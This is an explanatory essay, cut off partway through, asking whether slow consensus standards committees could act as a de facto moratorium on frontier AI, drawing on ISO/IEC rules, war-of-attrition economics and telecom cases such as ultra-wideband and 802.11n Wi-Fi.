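# Can slow consensus standard-setting work as a de facto development moratorium?

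## What standards are, who writes them, and what a moratorium would require

Technical standards are shared written rules for products and processes. They specify, for example, the pitch of a screw thread, the order of day and month in a date, or the tests that a machine guard must pass. Committees of engineers, company staff and public officials negotiate most of them, which usually takes years. Some people hope, and others fear, that this slowness could halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. If AI companies had to wait for agreed safety standards, and the committees took six years to agree, development would stop for six years without any government having to declare a pause. Such a halt would be a de facto moratorium, meaning a stop in deployment or development that no law declares but that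 results from a missing rule or approval.

Standards committees are slow, but a company waits for one only when something forbids it to go ahead or makes going ahead worse for it than waiting, and most standards do neither.

### What counts as a standard

A standard is usually defined as a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics, meant for repeated use, that its drafters have agreed by consensus and a recognised body has approved. This definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva bodies whose members are national standards organisations, and *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, also uses it. An AI company's own safety policy is therefore not a standard, however detailed it is, and neither is a statute. The European Union's law on standardisation adds that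 compliance with a standard is not compulsory, so any obligation has to come from outside the document, such as from a law that refers to it or a customer who demands a certificate.

In the current edition of their joint procedural rules, ISO/IEC (2026) define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must try to take everyone's views into account, but the agreement need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it. If they can't, they may record it and proceed, because the rules expressly deny objectors a veto.

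### Who sits on the committees

Private engineering societies began writing standards this way in the late nineteenth century, and they argued from the start about whether manufacturers should take part. Yates and Murphy's *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting* describes an 1898 meeting of American electrical engineers who wanted to standardise generators and motors. One professor objected that manufacturers would favour their own firms, and a consulting engineer replied that the committee needed them. The society appointed two professors, two General Electric engineers and two engineers from power companies that bought the equipment. At the IEC's founding meeting in 1906, the British delegate reported that no standardisation had succeeded without the manufacturers' cooperation.

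The bodies settled on balance among interests as the safeguard. Yates and Murphy report that in the United States, no single interest may customarily hold more than a third of the seats in a group that decides on a safety standard, or a majority in any other group. So the firms that a safety standard would restrain normally help to write it.

### From proposal to publication

An ISO/IEC standard goes through six stages. The AI Standards Hub, a British programme that helps people take part in standards work, finds much the same sequence at other standards bodies. A preliminary stage of up to two years may come before the six. In the table, "participating countries" are those that have signed up to work actively on the relevant committee.

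| Stage | What happens | Time for votes or comments | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, or another party with the right to do so, proposes a project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees | Two-thirds of participating countries that vote are in favour, and at least four or five of them supply experts |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a working draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the group |
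| Committee | Countries comment on a committee draft, and the group revises it as often as necessary | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus, in the chair's judgement |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating countries' votes are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on a final text, with no further technical changes | 6 weeks | Same as at enquiry |
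| Publication | Staff correct errors and issue the standard | Up to 6 weeks | None |

If an accepted project goes through each later stage once, the formal comment and voting periods add up to as little as 26 weeks. An uncontroversial project can need only the 12-week enquiry vote, because the rules let a committee skip the committee stage and send an approved enquiry draft straight to publication if it needs no technical changes. Most of a project's time goes to drafting and answering comments, since the committee must respond to every comment.

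Until recently, a committee chose at the outset whether to give itself 18, 24 or 36 months to publish a standard. ISO/IEC (2024) set out these options in the rules for their joint committee on information technology. ISO (2026) announced that the three tracks would end on 5 October 2026. Every project now has 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, and head office cancels projects that miss the limit.

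Even a modest document on a much easier subject than frontier AI safety can take the full three years. ISO/TC 154's *Adoption of a revision of ISO 34000 with no scope expansion* (2025) concerns a vocabulary of terms for dates and times. The committee opened the revision in September 2025, planned its first committee ballot for April 2027 and set publication for October 2028. Its *Nine-months limit date extension for ISO 8601-1* (2026) has since granted extra time for revising the standard behind dates in the form 2026-12-05.

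Two lesser-known ISO/IEC rules matter more for the moratorium idea than the deadlines do. If a standard is likely to arrive after firms have adopted another solution, the committee must cancel the project or turn it into a different document. If members cannot settle the technical issues in time, they may publish a Technical Specification, which has lower standing than a standard, while they keep seeking agreement. ISO/IEC evidently expect industry to proceed without waiting for a standard.

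Deadlock therefore tends to end in a cancelled project or a lesser document rather than an endless wait. A long-standing member of the ISO/IEC committee on information security, writing in ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, warns that countries could exploit the new limits by diverting an unwelcome project into side issues until its time runs out. This would stop the standard, but it would stop the product only if a law required the product to wait for the standard.

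### How other bodies differ

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, write some standards at the European Commission's request. Standards requested to support a particular EU law are called harmonised standards. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the Commission and the standards bodies check the draft against the request, and the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, authorities presume that a product which follows it meets the matching legal requirements, a benefit called the presumption of conformity. More than 3,600 harmonised standards exist, according to a Commission text published by Europaudvalget (2025), the Danish parliament's European affairs committee. CEN and CENELEC are now writing harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act.

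The European route is slower than the ISO/IEC one. CEN and CENELEC's *Updated CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné* puts the average time from request to citation at 6.1 years, based on 2024 data. Only about three of those years go on drafting and building consensus, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025), a summary of the Commission's own evaluation. CEN and CENELEC attribute a further 1.2 years to steps after publication, mostly the Commission's citation procedure, so a finished European standard could wait more than a year to take legal effect. Roughly half of the six years therefore has little to do with committees failing to agree.

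The Commission sees slow standard-setting as a problem rather than a useful brake. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* notes that the Commission counts it among the ten worst barriers in the EU's single market. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes the Commission's October 2026 proposal to cut the average time to four years and clarify when "common specifications" can serve as a fallback for standards that are not ready.

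Several other bodies write documents that people loosely call standards. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) bring engineers together directly, without national delegations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, has run open competitions for encryption in which researchers submit designs and attack each other's, and then made the choice itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidance, which tells companies how it expects to apply the law to a kind of product. This guidance is not binding. The agency writes it, usually after inviting public comment on a draft, and can finish it without anyone else's agreement.

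### Interface standards and safety standards

Interface standards let products work together, while safety standards keep products from harming people. Roberts and Ziosi illustrate interface standards with railway track, since no train can use a route that joins two different gauges. A missing interface standard can therefore delay a product without any law, because a telephone that cannot connect to the network is not worth selling. Companies want interface standards because compatibility gives them a larger market.

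A product without a safety standard still works, and the harm may fall on somebody other than the maker. Firms therefore usually won't adopt a safety standard, let alone wait for one, without pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion. The surest way to make such a standard hold back a product is a legal gate, a rule that forbids the product until a standard, regulation or approval exists.

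Standards for frontier AI are almost entirely about safety rather than compatibility. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and found comparatively little demand for common interfaces between different companies' models, apart from open-source models and some exchange of data. Interviewees described OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies as largely absent from the traditional standards bodies, partly because their products don't depend on the standards those bodies set. The study focused on fairness standards for language models, so it is weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, but the point about incentives applies to any kind of harm.

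Even when an interface is needed, people may not wait for a particular committee to standardise it. Roberts and Ziosi recall that ISO tried to write the standards for the internet but had little success, because support went to newer organisations such as the IETF.

### Four kinds of lateness

When people complain that standards "delay" a technology, they may mean any of four things. The committee may miss its date for finishing the standard. A government may postpone a legal obligation until the standard that spells it out is ready. The product may reach the market late. Or the research behind the product may slow down.

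One of these delays often happens without the others. Postponing a legal duty can even work against a moratorium, since companies may keep selling in the meantime with fewer obligations than the law intended. Research can also continue while a product is delayed, because an AI company can keep a model from the public, use it internally and train its successor. Slow standard-setting would work as a full moratorium only if the late standard delayed both the product and the research. Figures such as 36 months or 6.1 years measure only the time taken to produce the standard.

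Five questions help to keep these apart in any historical case:

1. What did the law and the market allow while the document was unfinished?
2. Was the document late?
3. Was the product late?
4. Who could go ahead anyway?
5. How did the wait end?

The third question is the hardest to answer well because it requires estimating when the product would have arrived if the standard had been ready. A product may also be late because the engineering is unfinished, the money has run out, customers don't want it, or a different regulator is holding it up. Sometimes a single cause delays both the standard and the product. ISO/IEC let committees study technologies that are still too immature for a target date, and in such a field both may be years away without either delaying the other.

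Comparisons provide limited evidence of whether a missing standard delayed products. If the product went on sale in a country that did not require the standard, or if a rival sold one built to a draft or private specification, the missing standard probably did not delay the others. A rush of launches straight after publication suggests that it did. Projects that companies dropped early because they could not tell what the rules would be are much harder to count, since they may leave no launch date, application or other public trace.

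## Why consensus committees take years, and who gains from the wait

Drafting a standard and answering comments take time even when everybody agrees, but economists who study standards committees have concentrated on the delay that arises because members want different standards. Most of this work concerns interface standards, where the conflict is easiest to see. All the firms want a shared design, but each prefers its own.

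Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, list the usual reasons for delay. A firm that has already sold many products wants a standard that those products meet. A firm with a patent on one design hopes to collect royalties. A firm whose design is nearly finished hopes to reach the market first, which gives its rivals a reason to stall. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2009) quote a committee participant who described other companies asking, "Why should I endorse something that you're ready to ship".

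### A war of attrition

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, were the first to model a consensus committee as a war of attrition, a game in which delay hurts both sides and lasts until one gives up. In their model, two firms each sponsor a design. Both firms would be better off with either design than with no standard, and the committee adopts one when the other's sponsor concedes.

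The alternative in their model is a market in which firms don't negotiate, and each commits to a design and hopes the other will follow. This is faster, but it more often leaves the firms with incompatible products. Farrell and Saloner found that the committee did better overall, even after allowing for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but can still commit to a design in the meantime, did better still. So even in a model where committees outperform markets, firms don't need to wait for the committee to finish.

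### How long the wait lasts

The length of the contest depends on what each firm stands to gain by winning and what it loses by waiting. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, sets out the algebra, which needs four quantities:

- W is the value of a firm's future profits, at the date of agreement, if the committee adopts its design.
- L is the smaller value if the committee adopts the rival's design.
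- r is the yearly discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values money that arrives a year later.
- s is the income that each firm earns per year for as long as nothing is agreed.

The s term is an illustration added to the standard model. Levin includes a yearly cost of continuing to fight, and an income is a negative cost.

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to concede now or hold out for a short time dt. Holding out postpones L, which costs the firm rL × dt, but the firm earns s × dt while it waits. The rival may also concede during that time, in which case the firm gains W − L. If the rival concedes at a rate of λ per year, the chance of this is λ × dt.

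Neither firm can have a fixed date for giving up, because a firm that was certain to concede later would do better to concede at the start and save itself the wait. Each must therefore concede at random, and that makes sense only if holding out and conceding are worth the same:

rL = s + λ(W − L)

Rearranging this gives the rate at which each firm concedes:

λ = (rL − s) / (W − L)

The contest ends when either firm concedes, so agreement arrives at twice this rate. The expected delay is one divided by 2λ:

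expected delay = (W − L) / (2(rL − s))

Take W = 100, L = 60 and r = 0.10, with the money in millions of dollars.

| Yearly income without a standard (s) | Rate at which each firm concedes, per year | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 0.10 | 5 years |
| 4 | 0.05 | 10 years |
| 5 | 0.025 | 20 years |
| 6 or more | 0 | Nobody concedes |

Individual contests vary widely around these averages. Even with no income, about one in twenty would last more than ten years. The cut-off is 6 because, at a discount rate of 10 percent, an income of 6 a year forever is worth 60, the same amount a firm gets by conceding.

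The more firms earn without a standard, the longer they take to agree on one, and the less the wait restrains them. This weakens the case for relying on slow committees to hold back a technology. In this example, the delays long enough to resemble a moratorium occur when firms are doing good business in the meantime, as AI companies now do without a safety standard. A law that kept both firms off the market would cut their income to zero, which would give both a stronger reason to settle and reduce the expected delay from ten years to 3.3.

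If a product is legally barred until a committee agrees on a standard, a member who doesn't want the product to arrive, or who sells an older one it would replace, gains from every year of the bar and has no reason to hurry.

### When one side can afford to wait

Firms are rarely as evenly matched as in the table. Levin also considers a version in which each firm has a small chance of being too stubborn ever to concede. Suppose that chance is 5 percent, and one firm earns 4 a year during the wait while the other earns nothing. With the other numbers unchanged, Levin's formula gives an 86 percent chance that the firm without income concedes immediately, since it expects its rival to outlast it. The committee would then finish quickly and adopt the rival's design. An incumbent's ability to wait can therefore decide what a standard contains without causing visible delay.

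Farrell and Simcoe also conclude that a contest of waiting may favour large firms' proposals, because small firms are often keener to have a standard. They cite an estimate that a medium or large company spends 50,000 dollars a year on each standards body it joins, and note that Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 in 2003.

The formula is useful for showing whether a change would lengthen or shorten the delay, but not for forecasting when a particular committee will finish, because the same game has other solutions. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, proved that lopsided solutions always exist. In Levin's simple version, one side gives in at once because it expects the other never to. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM in computing and AT&T in American telephony may once have been the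 side that others expected not to give in. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) point out that if each side also has private information about its own stake, there is generally a continuum of solutions. A given set of numbers then no longer implies a single expected delay.

Buyers also affect how much firms earn while they wait. When makers of 56K modems fought over rival designs, consumers seem to have put off buying, according to evidence Farrell and Simcoe cite in *Four Paths to Compatibility*. The makers settled on a compromise that combined parts of both designs. The formula predicts roughly this outcome when s is low, although a single case cannot show that poor sales caused the settlement.

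### Bargaining instead of waiting

A pure waiting contest can leave both firms worse off than a deal would. If each firm in the example earned 7 a year without a standard, continuing that way forever would be worth 70 to each. Together that is 140, compared with 160 if they agreed on a standard. The winner could pay the loser 20, leaving each with 80. But standards bodies discourage such payments. Firms that pay each other to agree on a design may break competition law, and some might submit poor proposals just to be paid to withdraw them.

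*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) models what happens when members can make other kinds of concession, such as a technical compromise or a promise to license a patent on generous terms. Each member sponsors a design, and the designs improve at random as the talks go on. Every round takes the members' time and money. At the end of a round, the member with the best design offers it to the others, with concessions if necessary, and the committee adopts it only if all of them accept.

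Some delay is worthwhile in this model because waiting may produce a better standard. If the members don't care whose design wins, they stop at the best time, when the expected improvement from another round no longer justifies the delay. They go on too long when the winner gains more than the losers (distributional conflict) and concessions are also costly. A concession is costly if each dollar the winner gives up is worth less than a dollar to the member who receives it.

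If there were conflict but no such waste, the winner could fully compensate the others for giving up their chance of winning later, and the committee would still stop at the right time. With both, full compensation costs the winner too much, so the losers hold out for a better offer or another chance to win with their own design.

Simcoe derives three predictions. More conflict usually lengthens the delay, more effective concessions shorten it, and conflict adds the most delay where concessions are least effective. The first prediction has exceptions because members also lose more from delay when the standard is more valuable. If the members had no conflict, higher stakes would make them decide faster.

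### Evidence from the internet's standards

Simcoe tested these predictions on the IETF, whose membership changed quickly during the 1990s and whose archives are public. In 1990 its meetings drew about 100 people, only about a third of them from companies that sold equipment. As the internet became a business, the private sector's share of participants rose from roughly half in 1993 to more than 80 percent in 2001.

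Anyone can post a draft to an IETF working group, which revises it until its chair judges there is "rough consensus". After a further review, the IETF publishes some drafts as proposed standards and others as informational or experimental documents, which it does not endorse. Simcoe used the unendorsed documents as a control group. They pass through the same steps as proposed standards, often in the same working group, so a slow chair or a hard technical problem should delay both kinds of document equally. Firms have little reason to fight over the unendorsed documents, because nobody has to comply with them.

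The data cover 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Proposed standards took an average of 774 days from the first draft to the last, and the unendorsed documents took 595. Standards may simply be harder to write, so Simcoe looked at whether the gap was wider in more commercial working groups. Simcoe measured how commercial a group was by the share of organisations on its mailing list with .com or .net addresses, called the "suit-to-beard" ratio in the study.

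Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time taken to set a standard, relative to the control group. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which added about 234 days, or nearly eight months, to a typical standard.

Other methods give estimates of different sizes but in the same direction. Comparing only documents from the same working group lowers the estimate to 5.4 days per point. Correcting for the possibility that authors moved their most controversial drafts into the unendorsed category raises the estimate to 12.3 days. Using standards alone, without the control group, gives 4.2 days. Over 30 points, these estimates imply an extra four to twelve months.

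The results by subject also fit the explanation. The effect was clearest for standards on applications and transport, the upper layers of the internet's design, where companies were inventing new products. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the layer that handles basic addressing and delivery, which engineers had largely settled before the companies arrived. Standards with authors from universities or non-profit organisations took about five months longer in the main estimate. Simcoe suggests this is because such authors have less to trade in negotiations, but the difference is no longer statistically significant when standards are compared only with others from the same working group.

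This is good evidence that commercial conflict slowed the IETF down, but the main calculation leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in timing unexplained. The share of company addresses is also an indirect measure of conflict. Simcoe found in earlier drafts of the paper that other documents cited the slower standards more often, which could mean that the extra time produced better standards. But important standards might attract both more argument and more citations.

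The main limitation for the moratorium question is that Simcoe measured documents rather than products. The data contain no launch dates, and Simcoe does not estimate how much the delays harmed users. The internet grew remarkably while its standards slowed down, and Microsoft and AOL were already fighting over instant messaging when both sent proposals to an IETF working group. An extra eight months of deliberation is therefore not evidence that users went without a product for that long.

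The results also come from interface standards. Simcoe thinks the same kind of conflict affects certification programmes and codes of conduct, which are closer to safety standards, but may take other forms there. Firms may comply poorly or look for a friendlier organisation, and neither would show up as a delay.

### How to end a deadlock

The one merit of waiting is that it helps the better design win. Farrell and Simcoe show this in a model where each firm knows the quality of its own design but not of its rival's. A firm with a better design gains more by winning, so it holds out longer. The delay is proportional to what they call vested interest, (W − L)/L, which is 40/60, or about 0.67, in the example above. There is no delay when winning and losing are worth the same. The contest performs worst when both designs are good, because the firms then wait a long time for a standard only slightly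 better than a coin toss would have given them.

Farrell and Simcoe then add to their model a neutral participant who cannot judge the designs but can end the contest by picking one at random. Often the best policy is to let the firms hold out for a while and then choose. By then, sponsors of weak designs will have conceded, because they would rather use a rival's better design than win with a poor one. Only good designs remain, so a random choice loses little quality. The neutral participant should step in sooner when vested interests are stronger.

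Committees are unlikely to agree to a coin toss, because a firm that knows its design is good will object. Farrell and Simcoe suggest more realistic substitutes. Independent members could hold the deciding votes, or a large customer could choose a design and lead the rest of the market to adopt it. A government agency could also announce that it will choose by a fixed date unless the industry agrees first. The European Commission's option to fall back on common specifications could put similar pressure on a committee.

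ISO's new time limit, by contrast, ends a late project without a standard. Farrell and Simcoe doubt that this kind of deadline does much, because members who still want a standard can start again, with a better idea of how stubborn the others are. Firms that earn well without a standard have even less to fear from a cancelled project.

Meeting more often would not solve the problem either. The firms in the model are effectively always meeting, yet they still delay because each is waiting for the other to give in. The IEC's experience is similar. Its 1991 annual report gave an average development time of 87 months. By 1994 the IEC had cut the time for approval and publication by 60 percent, but the earlier stages, in which members work out the technical content, took about as long as before.

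Reducing the stakes is more promising. Many standards bodies require members to license essential patents on reasonable terms, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. A committee can also include both designs as options, as one did to end an impasse over a modem standard. However, products that follow different options may not work together. Or a committee can start early, before firms have invested heavily in rival designs, but it may then misjudge what people will need, as the engineers who gave the internet too few addresses did.

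Firms that lose patience can also take their work elsewhere. Simcoe's *Governing the Anti-commons* (2013) describes how formally accredited standards bodies lost ground to less formal consortia over the preceding twenty years, especially in information technology, and streamlined their procedures in response. Firms can leave without the other side's agreement. When an IEEE committee on ultra-wideband radio disbanded after three years of deadlock, each rival camp already had its own consortium.

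## Telecommunications: products that depend on a shared interface

The ultra-wideband committee gave up on a standard at an IEEE meeting in Hawaii in January 2006. At the same meeting, another IEEE committee agreed on a compromise draft for 802.11n, a faster version of Wi-Fi. Network Computing reported both decisions in *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006). Neither committee had finished a standard, and American law did not require anyone to wait for one before selling products. Yet people could already buy the faster Wi-Fi, while ultra-wideband products for consumers barely existed.

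If a missing interface standard can hold back a product without any legal barrier, the effect should appear in radio products, where a camera that sends video by one design is useless with a television built for another. If two incompatible designs split the market evenly, two devices picked at random would fail to connect half the time. Buyers then have a reason to wait, and so do manufacturers who expect buyers to wait. Simcoe's IETF study timed only documents, but these products also have launch dates and some sales figures.

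| | Ultra-wideband | 802.11n Wi-Fi | First 5G services | US cellular telephones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was allowed meanwhile? | Sale in the US from 2002, but not in most other countries | Sale of equipment built to drafts or private designs | Service on a private specification | No service without a federal licence |
| Was the document late? | Yes, and the IEEE never finished it | Yes, it took about seven years | No, the first part came early | The licensing decision was years late |
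| Was the product late? | Yes, by a year or more | Not for homes, though some businesses waited | No | Yes, by seven to ten years |
| Who could go ahead anyway? | Any firm selling in the US | Any manufacturer | An operator with its own specification | Nobody in the US |
| How did the wait end? | The committee disbanded in 2006 | The IEEE approved the standard in 2009 | The committee finished the first part in 2017 | The regulator licensed two networks per city, and service began in 1983 |

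### Ultra-wideband's deadlock

Ultra-wideband radio spreads a very weak signal across a wide range of frequencies, so that other users of those frequencies should not notice it. Its backers hoped it would replace the cables between computers, cameras and televisions. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial use of the radio spectrum, opened an inquiry in 1998 and authorised the technology in 2002. CommLawBlog recounts that airlines, mobile operators, the GPS industry and the Department of Defense objected. After 2002, an American company could sell ultra-wideband equipment without the IEEE's approval.

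The IEEE approved its project, 802.15.3a, in December 2002. Within a year the committee had eliminated nearly two dozen proposals, leaving two serious contenders. Intel and Texas Instruments backed a design called MB-OFDM, which divides the spectrum into several bands. Motorola, whose chip business later became Freescale, backed one called direct sequence. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ultrawide Gap on Ultrawideband*, the camps disagreed about interference, power consumption and chip cost.

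A proposal needed 75 percent of the votes, and in November 2003 MB-OFDM received 58 percent. Just over a quarter of the voters could therefore block the other side indefinitely. According to CommLawBlog, both camps tried to pack the meetings with supporters, which the rules allowed. Intel's camp accused Motorola of stalling until its own chips were on sale. Another company, Pulse-LINK, offered a chip that could handle both designs, but the camps rejected it.

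Robert Heile, who chaired the working group above the committee, told IEEE Spectrum in 2003 that the delay would not hold back the market. He encouraged both camps to start selling, so that the committee could learn from real products and write a better standard. Under a plan revised in 2004, the committee was to submit a finished standard for approval in July 2005, but it never chose a design. On 19 January 2006, 94.7 percent of its voters agreed to disband, probably the group's only consensus in at least two years, according to Microwave Journal. In an email explaining the decision, Heile (2006) described a "total deadlock" in which one alliance would accept a joint proposal and the other had enough votes to block it.

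### How much the deadlock delayed products

The products were late. The Register's *UWB standard delay likely for a year (or more)* (2003) expected Motorola's to ship in 2004 and its rivals' to follow at the end of that year. It warned that companies would be nervous about buying non-standard equipment, though it thought consumers would mind less. TechNewsWorld's *UWB Standards Breakdown Impedes Product Progress* says the industry had expected a compromise by the end of 2004 and products in 2005, and it blames the dispute for the delay. When the committee disbanded, eWeek named only two newly announced devices, wireless USB extenders from Belkin and Gefen, both using Freescale's chips. Intel's camp had announced no finished products, and people suspected that its version would have to wait until 2007.

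Looking back in 2010, CommLawBlog reported that ultra-wideband was doing well in radar and imaging devices that see through walls, measure the level in a tank or find survivors under rubble. These devices came from the same long FCC proceeding, but each works on its own. Ultra-wideband products that had to communicate with each other were scarce, which CommLawBlog attributes to the standards fight. The comparison is imperfect because a police force will pay far more for a radar than a consumer will pay to get rid of a cable.

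There is also good evidence that the missing standard was not the only obstacle. Intel's camp, now organised as the WiMedia Alliance, had taken its design to Ecma International, another standards body. RF Globalnet's *Ecma Releases UWB Standard Based On WiMedia UWB Radio Platform* (2005) reported the standard's release in December 2005, a month before the IEEE vote. ISO and IEC later approved the same design, and ISO (2009) lists an edition confirmed as current in 2025. If companies had only been waiting for an approved standard, they should have launched many products soon afterwards, but the market research firm In-Stat expected only 265,000 ultra-wideband PCs to ship in 2008, according to Microwave Journal's *UWB market sees major setbacks but some progress*.

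Regulation probably explains part of the gap. Heile pointed out in 2003 that ultra-wideband was still illegal in most of the world, and In-Stat reported that the worldwide rules were settled only in 2008. Even in the United States, supporters of MB-OFDM complained that one of the FCC's technical rules put them at a disadvantage, and they did not get a waiver until 2005. National rules also differed, and Parks Associates' *WiQuest has closed its doors* relays the view that WiQuest, a leading chip start-up, failed partly because it struggled to meet them all with one chip. Others blamed chipsets that still cost about 15 dollars and the lack of a compelling use for the technology.

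Heile wrote in his email that regulatory uncertainty had played no part in the decision to disband, but that it probably made a standard premature anyway. That uncertainty could therefore have slowed the products even if the two camps had agreed.

Competition from Wi-Fi also hurt ultra-wideband. People already owned Wi-Fi equipment, and manufacturers were making it faster while the ultra-wideband camps argued. The recession came too late to explain the launches missed in 2005, but it may have hastened the collapse. *Intel ends ultra-wideband research* (Mahlong, 2008) reported that Intel was ending five years of work on a technology with performance, power and price problems, as support tightened ahead of an expected recession. WiQuest closed, and the WiMedia Alliance announced in 2009 that it would disband. The head of a surviving chip company told InternetNews' *Ultrawideband* that the economy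 had merely sped up a normal shake-out.

The deadlock probably delayed consumer products by a year or two, at a time when Wi-Fi was improving quickly. But it cannot explain on its own why they still sold poorly once they had an approved standard. *Ultra-Wideband Communications*, a 2015 review of the field's standoffs and failed predictions, still discussed how the high-speed version might be revived.

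### Fast Wi-Fi on sale before its standard

The 802.11n project began as a study group in 2002 and became a formal task group in September 2003, according to IT World Canada. It aimed to make Wi-Fi faster with MIMO, which uses several antennas to handle several signals at once. Bruce Kraemer, who chaired the IEEE's Wi-Fi group, recalled in eWeek's *IEEE Finally Approves 802.11n Standard* that many of the technologies were still university research topics in 2002. The project therefore spent some of its seven years on engineering rather than argument.

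Manufacturers did not wait for either to finish. In October 2004 Belkin was preparing to sell a router for about 180 dollars and a laptop card for about 130 under the name "Pre-N", using chips from a start-up called Airgo Networks. These were pre-standard products, which are sold on the basis of a draft or private specification before the standard is approved. In this case the committee had not yet agreed on a draft. Airgo's chief executive counted 36 proposals before the committee, but all of them used MIMO.

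The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group that certifies Wi-Fi equipment, tried to discourage companies from selling products before the 802.11n standard was finished. It threatened to revoke the certification of any product that claimed 802.11n capabilities and disrupted other certified equipment, according to InternetNews' *Airgo Reacts to Pre-11n ‘Paranoia’*. Belkin got around this by certifying its products under the older Wi-Fi standards and not claiming 802.11n compatibility. Airgo went on to sell more than four million MIMO chipsets while there was still no 802.11n standard, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hearing Multiple Signals*.

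Anyone who buys a pre-standard product risks the final standard being different. Manufacturers had sold the previous generation, 802.11g, months before its standard was complete, and a software update could make most of those devices comply. InternetNews' *Belkin Brings MIMO Home* notes that Belkin and Airgo could not promise the same for Pre-N, because the final specification might be years away.

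The unfinished standard delayed some sales of MIMO products, even though they were already in the shops, because some customers found them too risky. eWeek's *Airgo Wireless LAN Tech Due for Debut* reported that many businesses said they would not consider MIMO products until the IEEE had approved the standard. One was Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group whose network engineer wanted to be sure of broad support and compatibility.

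The committee's draft was also less settled than it had looked in Hawaii. Broadcom immediately scheduled a press conference to announce "draft 802.11n" chips, and Linksys, D-Link and Buffalo were soon selling equipment built to the draft. The wider Wi-Fi group then rejected the draft in a ballot that closed in April 2006. IEEE records show 149 votes in favour and 171 against, or 47 percent approval where 75 percent was needed. Voters submitted about 12,000 comments, compared with the usual 2,000 or so, according to Fierce Network's *Spotlight tough slog for 802.11n*. The draft-based products stayed on sale, although CRN's *It's Back To The Drawing Board For 802.11n Wireless Standard* quotes the chief executive of Airgo, which sold a competing design, questioning whether they were valid.

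A second draft passed in March 2007, by 231 votes to 46. The standard was still two and a half years from final approval, but in June 2007 the Wi-Fi Alliance began testing and certifying products built to this draft. Wi-Fi Alliance (2008) explained that draft-based products were reaching the market in growing numbers anyway and that certification would help ensure they worked together.

The Alliance had certified 325 products by June 2008 and more than 600 by July 2009. It expected nearly half of all Wi-Fi chipsets sold in 2008 to follow the draft, double the share in 2007. ABI Research forecast that 802.11n would make up 45 percent of shipments in 2009 (quoted in Wi-Fi Alliance, 2009). The two forecasts may not count the same things, but they suggest that the unfinished standard already had close to half the market.

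The IEEE finally approved 802.11n in September 2009. Products certified to the draft could use the final logo without retesting because they already met the core requirements. TWICE reported In-Stat's explanation that IEEE standards usually change little in the last stages of approval. Manufacturers did little to mark the approval, and several told Network Computing that their equipment had been ready for some time (*The Non-Issue of 802.11n Ratification*, 2009).

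### Why one wait mattered more

A Pre-N router was useful immediately because it worked with the Wi-Fi laptops already in the house, and the buyer could add a matching card for higher speed. An ultra-wideband adaptor had no older ultra-wideband equipment to connect to and could not communicate with devices from the rival camp, so its value depended much more on what other people bought later.

The Wi-Fi proposals shared a common core, so the committee could merge them into a broad compromise, and a company that started early could expect to keep much of its work. A researcher at Mitsubishi Electric told IEEE Spectrum that the ultra-wideband proposals were too different to merge, and that putting a separate radio for each design into one device would cost too much.

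Finally, Wi-Fi had a trusted organisation that could test whether products worked together. Its certificate gave most buyers the assurance of compatibility they wanted, even without an approved IEEE standard.

If standard-setting is a war of attrition, Wi-Fi companies had little reason to hurry, because they earned money while they waited. Low earnings should have pushed one of the two ultra-wideband camps to concede. Instead, both could leave the IEEE process, because the law let them sell products without an IEEE standard and another standards body was willing to approve one of the designs. Neither camp depended on a network owner that could refuse to connect its products, as AT&T once refused to connect other companies' equipment to its telephone lines.

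Frontier AI models are more like the Pre-N router than the ultra-wideband adaptor. People use them over the internet, on computers and phones they already own, and a customer can use one company's model without anyone else adopting it.

### 5G: an earlier standard and a private one

Companies that expect to profit from a standard can also make the committee move faster. 3GPP, a partnership of telecommunications standards bodies, writes the specifications for mobile networks. In February 2017 a group that included AT&T, Vodafone, Ericsson and Qualcomm called on it to speed up its work on 5G, according to NTT DOCOMO's *Global Mobile Industry Leaders Commit to Accelerate 5G NR for Large-scale Trials* (2017). The group asked 3GPP to finish the "non-standalone" version first. In this version, new 5G radios rely on an operator's existing 4G network.

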